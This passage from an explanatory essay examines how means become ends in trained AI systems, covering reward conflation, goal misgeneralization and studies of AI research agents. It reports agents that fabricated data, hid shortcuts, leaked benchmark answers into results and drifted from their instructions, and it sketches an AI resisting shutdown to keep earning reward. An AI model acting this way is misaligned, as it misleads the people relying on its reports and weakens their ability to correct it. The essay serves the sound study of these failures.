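Researchers have described two ways a means could become an end in a trained model. Developers may reward the means by mistake, so that an agent scores well by pursuing it and neglecting the goal. Or they may reward exactly what they want, but the model learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training.

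### A company, an employee and an AI

The most detailed comparison with people and organizations is in *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*. It compares a company with a humanitarian mission, an employee there with altruistic ideals, and an AI like the scenario's Agent-3. The AI's developers mostly reward it for doing well on difficult tasks, but also try to instill the principles of a written specification.

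| | Company | Employee | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow process that shapes it | The market | Evolution | The developer tries out different models and training methods |
| Faster process that shapes it | Years of responding to incentives | Learning over a lifetime | The training algorithm changes the weights |
| Slow thinking | Meetings and messages | Deliberate reasoning | Written reasoning before an answer |
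| Fast thinking | Quick decisions by individuals | Intuition | One pass through the network |
| Stated principles | Mission statement and code of conduct | What he tells himself about his ethics | The specification |
| What its conduct often amounts to | Rules out clear violations of the mission, then picks what brings most profit, power or prestige | Rules out clear violations of his ethics, then picks what brings most happiness, status, wealth or power | Unknown |

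Kokotajlo calls the AI's entry in the last row "the quadrillion-dollar question". The entries beside it describe an agent that doesn't weigh its principles against its interests. His example is a company that would drop everything to help if a disaster struck outside its doors, but never donates to disaster relief elsewhere. An AI that worked this way would pass any test that gave it a chance to commit a blatant violation, but would follow other goals wherever the right course was debatable.

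He then supposes that an agent really lives by its principles until its incentives start to reward something else, and lists what could change. The goal itself may change, as when an employee quietly stops believing in the cause. The words may stay while their meaning shifts, so that a model trained to be honest comes to regard a misleading statement as a convenient turn of phrase. Attention may shift, as when an employee who has found disagreement stressful learns to avoid it and says he dislikes office politics. Beliefs may also change. An engineer who thinks the US military is unethical may get a lucrative offer from a defence contractor and begin to think better of it. Or nothing may change, because the training algorithm cannot get from the present weights to better-scoring ones.

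Only a change in the goal is clearly goal displacement. An agent whose beliefs have shifted still has its original goal, and better evidence might correct those beliefs. It is hard to tell from outside which has changed, as it was with the Livermore designers, whose convictions matched their work. Kokotajlo describes how an AI's beliefs could also come to match its work. Its specification requires it to act in humanity's best interests, and it concludes that humanity would be better off if AI advanced more slowly. Considering this question takes time from its tasks, so it scores worse than a model that assumes the company is right. Training would therefore favour the belief that the company is right, even though nobody set out to teach it.

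The table shows that the three agents have parts with similar roles, and the list shows that similar pressures could act on them. Kokotajlo supports both claims with everyday examples but gives no data on how often each outcome occurs.

### How a subgoal could lose its reason

The forecast also describes step by step how a means could become an end inside a model. The process begins with a model that earlier training has settled into one role, such as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Developers then train it extensively with reinforcement learning on long tasks that it must do on its own.

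During these tasks, the model learns that it does better when it gathers information, accumulates resources and impresses people. At first it does these things because it reasons that they help it be a good assistant. Kokotajlo calls this reasoning from a goal to the steps that serve it "backchaining". Backchaining uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually reduces it until it almost never happens. The model still accumulates resources, but now as a terminal goal rather than as a way to be a good assistant.

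A made-up calculation shows when this would pay. Suppose that checking whether a subgoal still serves the goal costs the model an amount c of reward on every task. In a fraction q of the training tasks, the subgoal does not serve the goal, and a model that pursues it anyway loses an amount L. Training then favours a model that skips the check if

c > q · L

Suppose the full reward for a task is 1, and checking whether a subgoal is still useful reduces the reward by 0.01. If the subgoal is useless in one task out of 1,000, and pursuing it there forfeits the whole reward, skipping the check saves 0.01 per task and loses 0.001 on average, so training would remove the check. If the subgoal is useless in one task out of 20, skipping the check loses 0.05 on average, so training would keep it. For a research agent, a cancelled project is a task in which the usual means no longer serves the goal,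 so whether training preserves the check depends heavily on how many cancelled projects it includes.

The account is weakest at its last step, where a subgoal that the model no longer reasons its way to becomes a terminal goal. A driver who brakes at a red light does not rehearse the reason, but he still knows it, and he drives on if a police officer waves him through. The model's subgoal might likewise be only a habit, which it would drop as soon as someone told it to. Allport conceded a similar point about people, that a skill loses its driving force once it becomes automatic. To be a terminal goal, the subgoal would have to keep guiding the model's plans when something blocks the usual way of reaching it. Kokotajlo offers the account as a story of how things might go and cites no experiment in which this happened.

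He applies the idea to subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose. Learning important things is one, so he suggests that an AI might develop a "curiosity drive". It might also develop something like boredom, because highly repetitive situations are often traps. The curiosity drive is the closest thing in the forecast to a research drive, although a curious agent might not mind when someone stops its work.

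Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, each estimated how likely various goals were to be prominent in an AI at Agent-3's level.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
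| Proxies and widely useful subgoals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an AI could have several of these goals at once. Larsen thinks proxies are far more likely than reward-seeking, while Kokotajlo thinks the two are equally likely. The table has no separate figure for a research drive. The proxies row covers everything from curiosity to a fondness for making score counters go up, so each forecaster's probability for a research drive that arose this way can be no higher than that row's figure, and is presumably much lower.

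The forecast also includes an objection to the whole category, which is that pursuing the goal developers intend usually earns high reward too, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn a proxy instead.

### A reward that pays for the means

Sometimes developers reward the proxy directly. Success on a hard task is rare, and a model learns faster if it also earns points for progress, so they often reward intermediate steps. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a paper in the 2026 proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) ask how much harm this can do.

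They study an artificial world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where its reward is 0 per step. Its attempts to leave usually fail, but occasionally it reaches an instrumental state, where its reward is -1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to try to move on, and the worst is to reach the instrumental state and stay there.

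Suppose the terminal state gives a reward of 100 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the developers' reward function mistakenly gives 5 for each step in the instrumental state, an agent that keeps cycling earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that settles in the instrumental state earns 5 per step but never reaches the terminal state again. Even a mistaken reward of 1, a hundredth of the reward for the real goal, would be enough to make the agent stay.

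Marklund and colleagues define the mistake more generally. The value of a state is the future reward, above the long-run average, that an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. A state can have a high value and no reward, as a half-finished proof does. A reward function conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale or a constant,

proxy reward = (1 − β) · true reward + β · value

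where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Their main theorem applies to any fixed degree of conflation, however slight. If the terminal reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough, an agent that maximizes the proxy ends up with the worst possible average of −1.

A reward function can conflate means with ends even if nobody adds points by hand, because developers often infer it from people's choices. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes the person likes vegetables will cook more of them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

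The same ambiguity affects a common way of training AI. People compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and developers fit a reward function to those choices, assuming that people judge only what happens in each clip. But people also think ahead and prefer a clip that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare single steps, then with unlimited data the standard method learns the value instead of the reward, completely conflating the two. Longer clips produce a mixture of value and reward. A person grading research transcripts could easily judge this way, for instance by preferring one that ends with a clever experiment ready to run.

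The mistake is severe when an agent can rarely return to states with high reward but can often return to some states that have high value and much lower reward than average. Research plausibly meets both conditions. A result is new only once, but an agent can start another experiment at any time, and experiments use up money and processors until one produces a result.

A made-up case shows how this could work for a research agent. Suppose that a finding takes 12 steps, includes one experiment and is worth 1. An empty experiment, which leads to nothing, takes 1 step. To encourage hands-on work, the developers add a bonus b for every experiment. In 120 steps, an agent that pursues findings makes ten of them and earns 10 + 10b. An agent that runs only empty experiments earns 120b. The empty experiments pay better when

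120b > 10 + 10b, or b > 1/11

| Bonus per experiment | Score for pursuing findings | Score for empty experiments | Higher-scoring agent's findings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 60 | 0 |

The best strategy switches abruptly from only pursuing findings to finding nothing when the bonus passes 1/11 of a finding's value. Harder research needs a smaller bonus to cause this switch. If a finding takes n steps, the threshold is 1/(n − 1), so for a finding that takes 1,000 steps, a bonus of about a thousandth of its value is enough.

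Developers can avoid this without giving up intermediate rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, the agent gains points when it moves to a more promising position and loses them when it falls back, so it gains nothing overall by going in circles. For research, the grader would have to take back the bonus for an experiment that turned out not to help. Someone would have to judge how promising a line of work is at each stage, and judge it well enough that the agent cannot fool them.

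Video games provide real examples. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from people's judgements, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, a boat earned points for hitting targets along a racecourse, and circled through the same targets without finishing a lap. Anyone watching would notice these small failures. Marklund and colleagues imagine a subtler one in an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. If the AI earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it may keep asking for one-minute exercises and never move on to the longer ones that would cure the patient and end the sessions.

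They also describe an unusual way an AI could come to avoid shutdown. The usual argument is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it can achieve little once it is off. In their version, the AI's operators want it to shut down, so the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown. The AI stays on to keep collecting that reward.

Marklund and colleagues proved their main theorem only for the three-state world and leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. The theorem describes the policy that maximizes the proxy, and training may never produce that policy. For example, a model that has always earned its reward from findings might not discover the strategy of running empty experiments.

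The agent in the illustration also lacks a research drive, because it makes no progress and gains nothing from making any. It is more like the employment interviewers who held as many short interviews as they could. For this mechanism to produce a research drive, developers would have to make the same mistake with findings. They want research for the sake of something else, such as new medicines or profit, but they reward findings because those are easier to score. If the reward does not depend on whether anybody still needs the findings, an agent has no reason to take that into account.

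### The wrong goal under the right reward

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small networks that played simple video games. In one game, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The mouse could still find its way through mazes it had never seen, but it used that skill to reach the corner, even though the reward was for reaching the cheese.

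Kokotajlo uses the maze to answer the objection that a model could just as well learn the intended goal. In training, a mouse that seeks the cheese earns the same reward as one that heads for the corner, so the reward does not determine which goal the network learns. That depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, and nobody can yet predict this reliably.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined a network from the same project that had been trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close. They also found 11 channels, or groups of numbers, in the network that tracked the position of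 the cheese. By changing a single number in one channel, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose.

This network had therefore learned both goals, and its surroundings determined which one it followed. A model may not have a single true goal. A research agent could likewise drop some cancelled projects at once and keep working on others, depending on incidental details such as how close it was to a result.

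Another of the games is closer to goal displacement, because the agent learned to pursue a means to the goal its developers rewarded. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues instead gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to pick up the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was already carrying. The researchers suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned a reward.

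The keys experiment shows that training can produce a simple version of the behaviour. But the agent was a small network that reacted to the picture on the screen and could not read instructions, so nobody could tell it that it had enough keys. Language models can read instructions, and the claim about research agents is that telling them they had done enough would not stop them.

There is some evidence of a milder effect in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. On a grid with two equally short paths, it took the one with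 the key 67.3% of the time, whereas an agent indifferent to the key would have done so about half the time.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the useless key distracts the model, although collecting it earned nothing. When there was no door, the model still reached its goal in 98.9% of runs, so the distraction did little harm. The result shows that something that looks like a means but serves no purpose can attract a language model, though the attraction here was much too weak to call a drive.

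Langosco and colleagues also found that more varied training helps. In a game where the agent had to collect a coin, it learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, because the coin had always been there. It did much better once just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. In the maze, however, the mouse kept relying on the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

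*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare training cases in which two goals conflict may not be enough to teach a model the right one. Training never finds the perfect policy, so developers accept one that falls slightly short of the highest possible reward. If the conflicting cases make up a smaller share of training than that shortfall, a model can pursue the wrong goal in all of them and still count as good enough. For example, if one research task in 1,000 ends with a cancellation, an agent that ignores every cancellation loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, and developers who accept models within 1% of the best possible score would not notice.

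They propose having a second program choose the training situations. It looks for those in which the agent's reward falls furthest below what it could have earned, so an agent that ignores the cheese gets more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the agent from learning the wrong goal. In their experiments, the existing versions did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

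Both the proof and the method assume that developers can build the revealing situations and will reward the right behaviour in them. That seems feasible for a cancelled project. It is harder when continuing the research would be a mistake for reasons the developers have not thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show only that ordinary training permits the wrong goal, and they do not estimate how often a network would learn it.

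### How to tell the two failures apart

A wrong reward and a wrong goal can produce the same conduct, but Langosco and colleagues point out that the amount of reward the agent receives distinguishes them. An agent with a wrong reward scores well for doing something its developers dislike, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a right reward scores badly once the situation changes, because it is pursuing something else.

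| | Wrong reward | Right reward, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The grader pays for a means | The grader pays for the real goal, but a means nearly always goes along with it |
| New situation | The agent neglects the goal and scores well | The agent pursues the means and scores badly |
| Research example | Every experiment earns a bonus, so the agent runs empty ones | Work on a cancelled project earns nothing, but the agent continues it |
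| Remedy | Change what the grader pays for | Train on more cases in which the means and the goal conflict |

The two can also combine. Developers might reward a model for running experiments, notice that it runs too many, and withdraw the reward, but find that it still runs too many. The model would then resemble Allport's workers, who kept up their pace after the extra pay stopped. In a model, though, this persistence is weak evidence of a motive. Its weights stop changing when training ends, so by default it keeps doing what it learned to do, with or without a reward. If training continues, the unrewarded experiments now lower the model's score, and the algorithm will tend to remove them.

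A better test is to tell the model plainly that the experiments no longer count and that nobody wants them. A model that ran them for points or out of habit has no reason to look for a way around this. A model that invents a new justification for running them is behaving more like an agent that wants them for their own sake, although it may only have misunderstood.

### Proxy failure in brains, institutions and machines

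In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) say they think that failures of this kind in people and machines have a single cause, which they call proxy failure. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid residents for each dead rat and later, to avoid heaps of corpses, for each tail. Soon people saw live rats without tails, and some residents began to breed rats for the money. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more rats than before.

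John and colleagues describe every such case as one in which a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the proxy was the number of tails, and the agents were the residents. Pressure towards failure arises when the agents' rewards or survival depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough that agents can raise the proxy without serving the goal.

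Neither condition requires anyone to cheat on purpose, or even to be conscious. John and colleagues treat dopamine as the brain's proxy for how valuable an action is. The agents are patterns of neural activity that compete for attention and time, and a drug that directly raises dopamine strengthens the patterns that lead to taking it. Their table of examples includes Merton's goal displacement, with senior bureaucrats as the regulator and junior ones as the agents. It also includes AI, where the agents are the strategies a system might adopt.

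This last choice fits reinforcement learning well, since high scores strengthen a strategy much as the Hanoi payments encouraged whichever trade produced the most tails. A strategy can win without any intention behind it. Models can therefore fail in this way even though they have no careers or ambitions, because the scoring takes the place of the official's ambition.

John and colleagues accept that some proxies are tied so closely to the goal that an agent can hardly raise the proxy without serving the goal. This would help explain why Kelman and Friedman found no distortion from the waiting-time target in English emergency departments. Regulators under pressure themselves also tend to correct bad proxies. An AI company whose agents ran uninformative experiments would waste expensive computing time, so it would have a strong reason to find out why. John and colleagues also expect more complex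 systems to fail more often, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

The theory explains wrong rewards better than changed motives. A Hanoi rat breeder wanted money, and he lost interest in tails when the payments stopped. Merton described officials who come to care about the rule itself, and the theory's four terms leave out this change. Addicts go on wanting a drug that harms them, but the drug keeps acting on the brain's own signal of value. The proxy is still being rewarded, so addiction is not an example of the change Merton described. The theory therefore supports an analogy between organizations and score-seeking agents, but it gives little support to one between driven scientists and agents with a research drive.

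### A claim that language models repeat Merton's pattern

*When the Means Become the End* (Lalitha A R, April 2026), a draft that credits Anthropic's model Claude as co-author, draws a much closer connection with Merton. It describes a researcher who asks a language model to write a log entry on why a paper matters to her project. The model returns four tidy sections with accurate claims, citations and limitations, but a reader six months later could not tell from them why the paper was worth keeping. The model completed the entry without serving its purpose, a failure the draft calls "structurally identical" to goal displacement in bureaucracies.

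Lalitha A R predicts that a model will serve a task's purpose less well as the format instructions become more detailed. She proposes to test this with three versions of the same task. One states only the purpose, another adds suggested sections and a rough length, and the most detailed has required headings, word limits and compulsory elements. Readers would then try to use what the model wrote, for example to decide whether a paper is worth reading. People would do the same tasks for comparison. The design is sensible because it measures whether the text is useful to readers, not whether it looks complete. She reports no results, so the prediction remains a hypothesis.

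The evidence she cites for it is indirect. In a 2023 study of web navigation, a system that used one prompt to summarize each page and another to choose the next action scored 38.2 on long tasks, while a system that did both in one prompt scored 7.4. That suggests a model does worse when it has too much to handle at once, but it doesn't show that headings and word limits make a model lose track of why it is writing.

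The draft also undermines its own comparison with Merton. Lalitha A R attributes the bureaucrat's conduct to career incentives and the model's to the way it divides its attention while producing an answer. She writes that the model has no motive in the psychological sense. If so, the two cases have the same outcome but different causes. She also argues that detailed rules help people and hinder models, but Merton's officials were people, and in his account their devotion to detailed rules made them fail their clients.

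She says her claim covers only what happens while a model answers a prompt, not training. So even if her experiment succeeded, it would not show that training had given a model a new goal. A user who got a useless log entry could delete the template and ask again, whereas a research drive would have to persist after the request changed.

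## What AI research agents do when the measure and the finding part

Research agents leave behind logs, code and finished papers, so people can look for goal displacement in what the agents have done. If a means has become an end for them, three things should follow:

1. An agent will produce work that scores well at the expense of true findings, and will do so more often where a grader cannot easily tell good work from bad. Measures displaced goals in organizations under similar conditions.
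2. An agent that has pursued one goal for a long time will keep pursuing it after its instructions call for another, as Allport's workers kept up their pace after the bonus ended.
3. An agent that has learned to game one task will game others too. A trick for one test may be useless elsewhere, but an agent that has come to value high scores would look for a new trick.

An agent can also report a false result because it made a mistake or because it followed a badly designed program.

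| Explanation | What the agent pursues | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement | A score or an old habit, although it could do the work and knows what the work is for | Rewarding something else in training |
| Incompetence | The finding, but it makes mistakes | A more capable model |
| A badly set task | Whatever its instructions or its program ask for | Better instructions or a better program |

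### Undisclosed data and favoured results

According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah told a research integrity conference in Vancouver that two AI research systems fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. He said they also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The preprint behind the talk, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), supports a narrower claim.

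The two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, are open-source programs that use language models to plan a study, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task for them so that it could not have been in their training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the string is accepted. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method that learns the rule from examples.

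To find out whether the systems would cheat by looking at the test answers, the researchers secretly gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test items. Even a method that has learned the rule perfectly will then disagree with the wrong labels, so

highest honest accuracy ≈ 1 − share of wrong labels

or about 80% and 70%. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy three times and 97% once. It had not looked at the answers. In these runs it had used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this.

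Agent Laboratory took similar shortcuts in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. In one, it made up a data set, and the reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. Its method then scored 66%, below the 70% that the researchers had given it as the best previous result. If it had made up the data to get a high score, it could probably have beaten that figure. Luo and colleagues suspect that feedback inside The AI Scientist v2 favours quick solutions with high scores, but the Agent Laboratory run suggests that a system may take a shortcut just because it is quick.

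The papers are misleading whatever the cause. They fit the first prediction, because each system finished a paper by taking shortcuts in the experiment it was supposed to report. But carelessness would produce the same papers, since a program that drafts its report many steps after taking a shortcut can easily omit it.

Two further tests produced more evidence of carelessness than of score-seeking. In one, the systems chose four data sets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory took the first four, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, favored easy data sets when the list included the best previous score on each. It then made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without the scores.

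In the other test, the systems could report either or both of two equally valid measures of accuracy. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure. In half of those runs, the researchers had placed the wrong labels so that this measure would look worse than the other. They found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering measures.

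The evidence for selective reporting comes from the step where each system picks an experiment to develop further or report. Researchers normally choose between methods on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. If they choose by test score, they partly select for luck, and the winner will do worse on new data. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, which should not have changed the system's choice.

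| System | Experiment picked | With the original test scores | With the test scores reversed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% |

The problem here is mainly a badly set task. The systems' developers let the selection step see the test scores, much as the managers of Blau's employment agency chose to count interviews. The researchers also prepared the candidates themselves, so the experiment shows a bias in how the systems choose but doesn't measure how many failed runs the systems left out of their finished papers.

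Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the core findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already come with warnings that people must oversee every stage. The systems are also old by 2026 standards. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025.

### How much checking changes the incentive

Luo and colleagues also measured how hard these flaws are to detect. They had another language model audit projects, half of which contained a flaw, some planted by the researchers. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, hardly better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

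A made-up training scheme shows what this difference could do to an agent's incentives. Suppose that developers use the auditor as a grader. A paper earns 1 point if it reports a success and the auditor does not flag it, and otherwise earns nothing. A cheating agent can report a success every time, while an honest agent succeeds in a share h of its projects. Cheating then pays if

1 − (share of flawed papers flagged) > h · [1 − (share of sound papers flagged)]

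| What the auditor sees | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Cheating pays if honest work succeeds less than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The paper alone | 47% | 44% | 95% of the time |
| The paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 31% of the time |

With the weaker audit, training would favour cheating on almost any real research problem. The stronger audit would limit this to problems where honest work usually fails, but much ambitious research involves such problems, so some pressure to cheat would remain. The calculation shows where training would favour cheating, but doesn't estimate how often present agents cheat.

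### Self-correction among 936 agents

Schmidgall also helped to lead a far larger study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which the research platform alphaXiv published in November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks on a shared server, where the agents posted and discussed papers. People chose the topics, budgets and hardware, and the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The report has not been peer-reviewed, and CafeF's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

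In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting the claims. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* quotes one agent that announced an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" and said that such a thing should be shared. The other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct, or may have missed their errors or kept quiet about them.

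These corrections count against the first prediction, because an agent that cared only about impressive results would have left its headline unchanged. But the community also gave agents less reason to keep an impressive headline. Negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that the evidence supported their main hypothesis. The agents may therefore have been honest because they had little to lose by it. The same explanation is plausible for the interviewers in Blau's cooperative section, whose supervisor gave the statistics less weight.

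One laboratory founded a journal in the final week, with agents as editors and referees. When its referees were out of action, the agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

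The last of these would be fraud if a human researcher did it on purpose. A programmer can also write such a line while testing a script and forget to remove it, so the code alone does not prove intent to deceive. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

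Referees that read only the text did much worse than the editor. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions stated the limitation. Correcting a draft would have raised an agent's chance of avoiding the objection only from 5 in 16 to 6 in 16. Training that rewarded agents for satisfying such referees would give them almost no reason to correct their drafts.

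A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. These rates do not apply to the agents' papers in general, because the scripts tested only points the referees had already criticized.

The agents also drew conclusions that their data did not support. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Yet two AI judges compared 202 agent papers with similar human ones, without knowing which were which, and rated the agents much higher at matching claims to evidence. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports average scores of 9.32 out of 10 for agents and 7.23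 for people. The humans scored slightly higher on novelty, at 7.45 to 7.05.

The judges' score for matching claims to evidence is itself a proxy, and it may be unreliable because the judges read only the text. The study also gave 21 set-ups of text-only judges a simple test with scrambled words, and all failed. An agent can earn a high score from such a judge by sounding careful, even if its conclusion doesn't follow from its data.

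Most of these faults look like incompetence. Human researchers often misread null results too, and errors in code go unnoticed when nobody runs it, whatever the author wanted. To test for goal displacement, researchers could tell some agents that a referee will run their code and others that nobody will, then compare the drafts. If only the agents told that nobody will run their code cut corners, inability could not explain the difference.

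One set of controlled trials did vary the measure. When agents could see each other's scores, they converged on whichever approach took an early lead and explored less. This is closer to displacement, because showing the score changed what the agents worked on. But copying a leader can be sensible when time is short, so the trials don't show that the agents valued the score for itself.

### Old goals after a change of instructions

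Testing the second prediction requires an agent that has spent a long time on a means and must then return to the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), set up this situation in a simulated investment fund. They told a model to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but first to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size. The model worked towards profit for 2 to 64 rounds, then had 10 rounds to notice that the fund was large enough, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others.

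Their main score compares the model with one that had pursued low emissions from the start:

drift = share invested as instructed by the comparison model − share invested as instructed by the tested model

If the comparison model put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested model put 60% of its budget into them, the drift is 0.2. A second score measures how many of the old, profitable stocks the tested model failed to sell.

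The four models, all from 2024, each drifted to some extent, usually more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 simulations. But after 64 rounds, under pressure from emails and news articles to pursue profit, it kept most of the stocks it should have sold, with a score of 0.72 out of 1. The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

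This resembles goal displacement, and Arike and colleagues designed the test to look for early signs of an AI adopting an instrumental goal permanently. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time to find the cause:

- They replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most models drifted much less, so the distance from the original instruction was not the main cause.
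- They replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of such replies, as if the models were copying their own past behaviour even when it made no sense.
- They deleted the record of the profit phase but left the stocks in place. Drift no longer increased with the length of that phase.

They concluded that the models mostly continue the pattern in the record of their earlier actions, but called the result with random strings only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

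The deletion test shows a large difference from the human cases. Merton's officials and Allport's banker held their attachments in their minds, while the models' attachment to profit depended on a text file. Their weights had not changed, and starting again with an empty file largely removed the attachment. It was therefore a habit rather than a new terminal goal, but it could still cause trouble in a research agent that works for days from a record of its own earlier steps.

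Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the models to maximize profit, then pressured them to focus on emissions instead. Every model except the old GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations.

The newer models did less well when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift and usually made it worse. Models that reason in writing before they act resisted the drift better. In the hardest version of the test, GPT-4o mini had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal before the handover, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within 10 rounds.

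Most of the models that failed this version had identified the right goal but followed it only halfway. They put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. This is a failure of execution, and in some cases the instructions were partly responsible. After taking over from GPT-4o mini in the pressure test, GPT-5-mini drifted from its goal when the prompt did not specify whether the budget included stocks the fund already held. When Menon and colleagues added a sentence specifying that it did, the model followed its goal consistently.

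Another test changed the original instruction partway through without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons in writing usually switched to the new one. This isn't clear evidence that the first two models were attached to the old goal, because they may have missed the change to an instruction at the top of a long record.

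### Whether gaming spreads to other tasks

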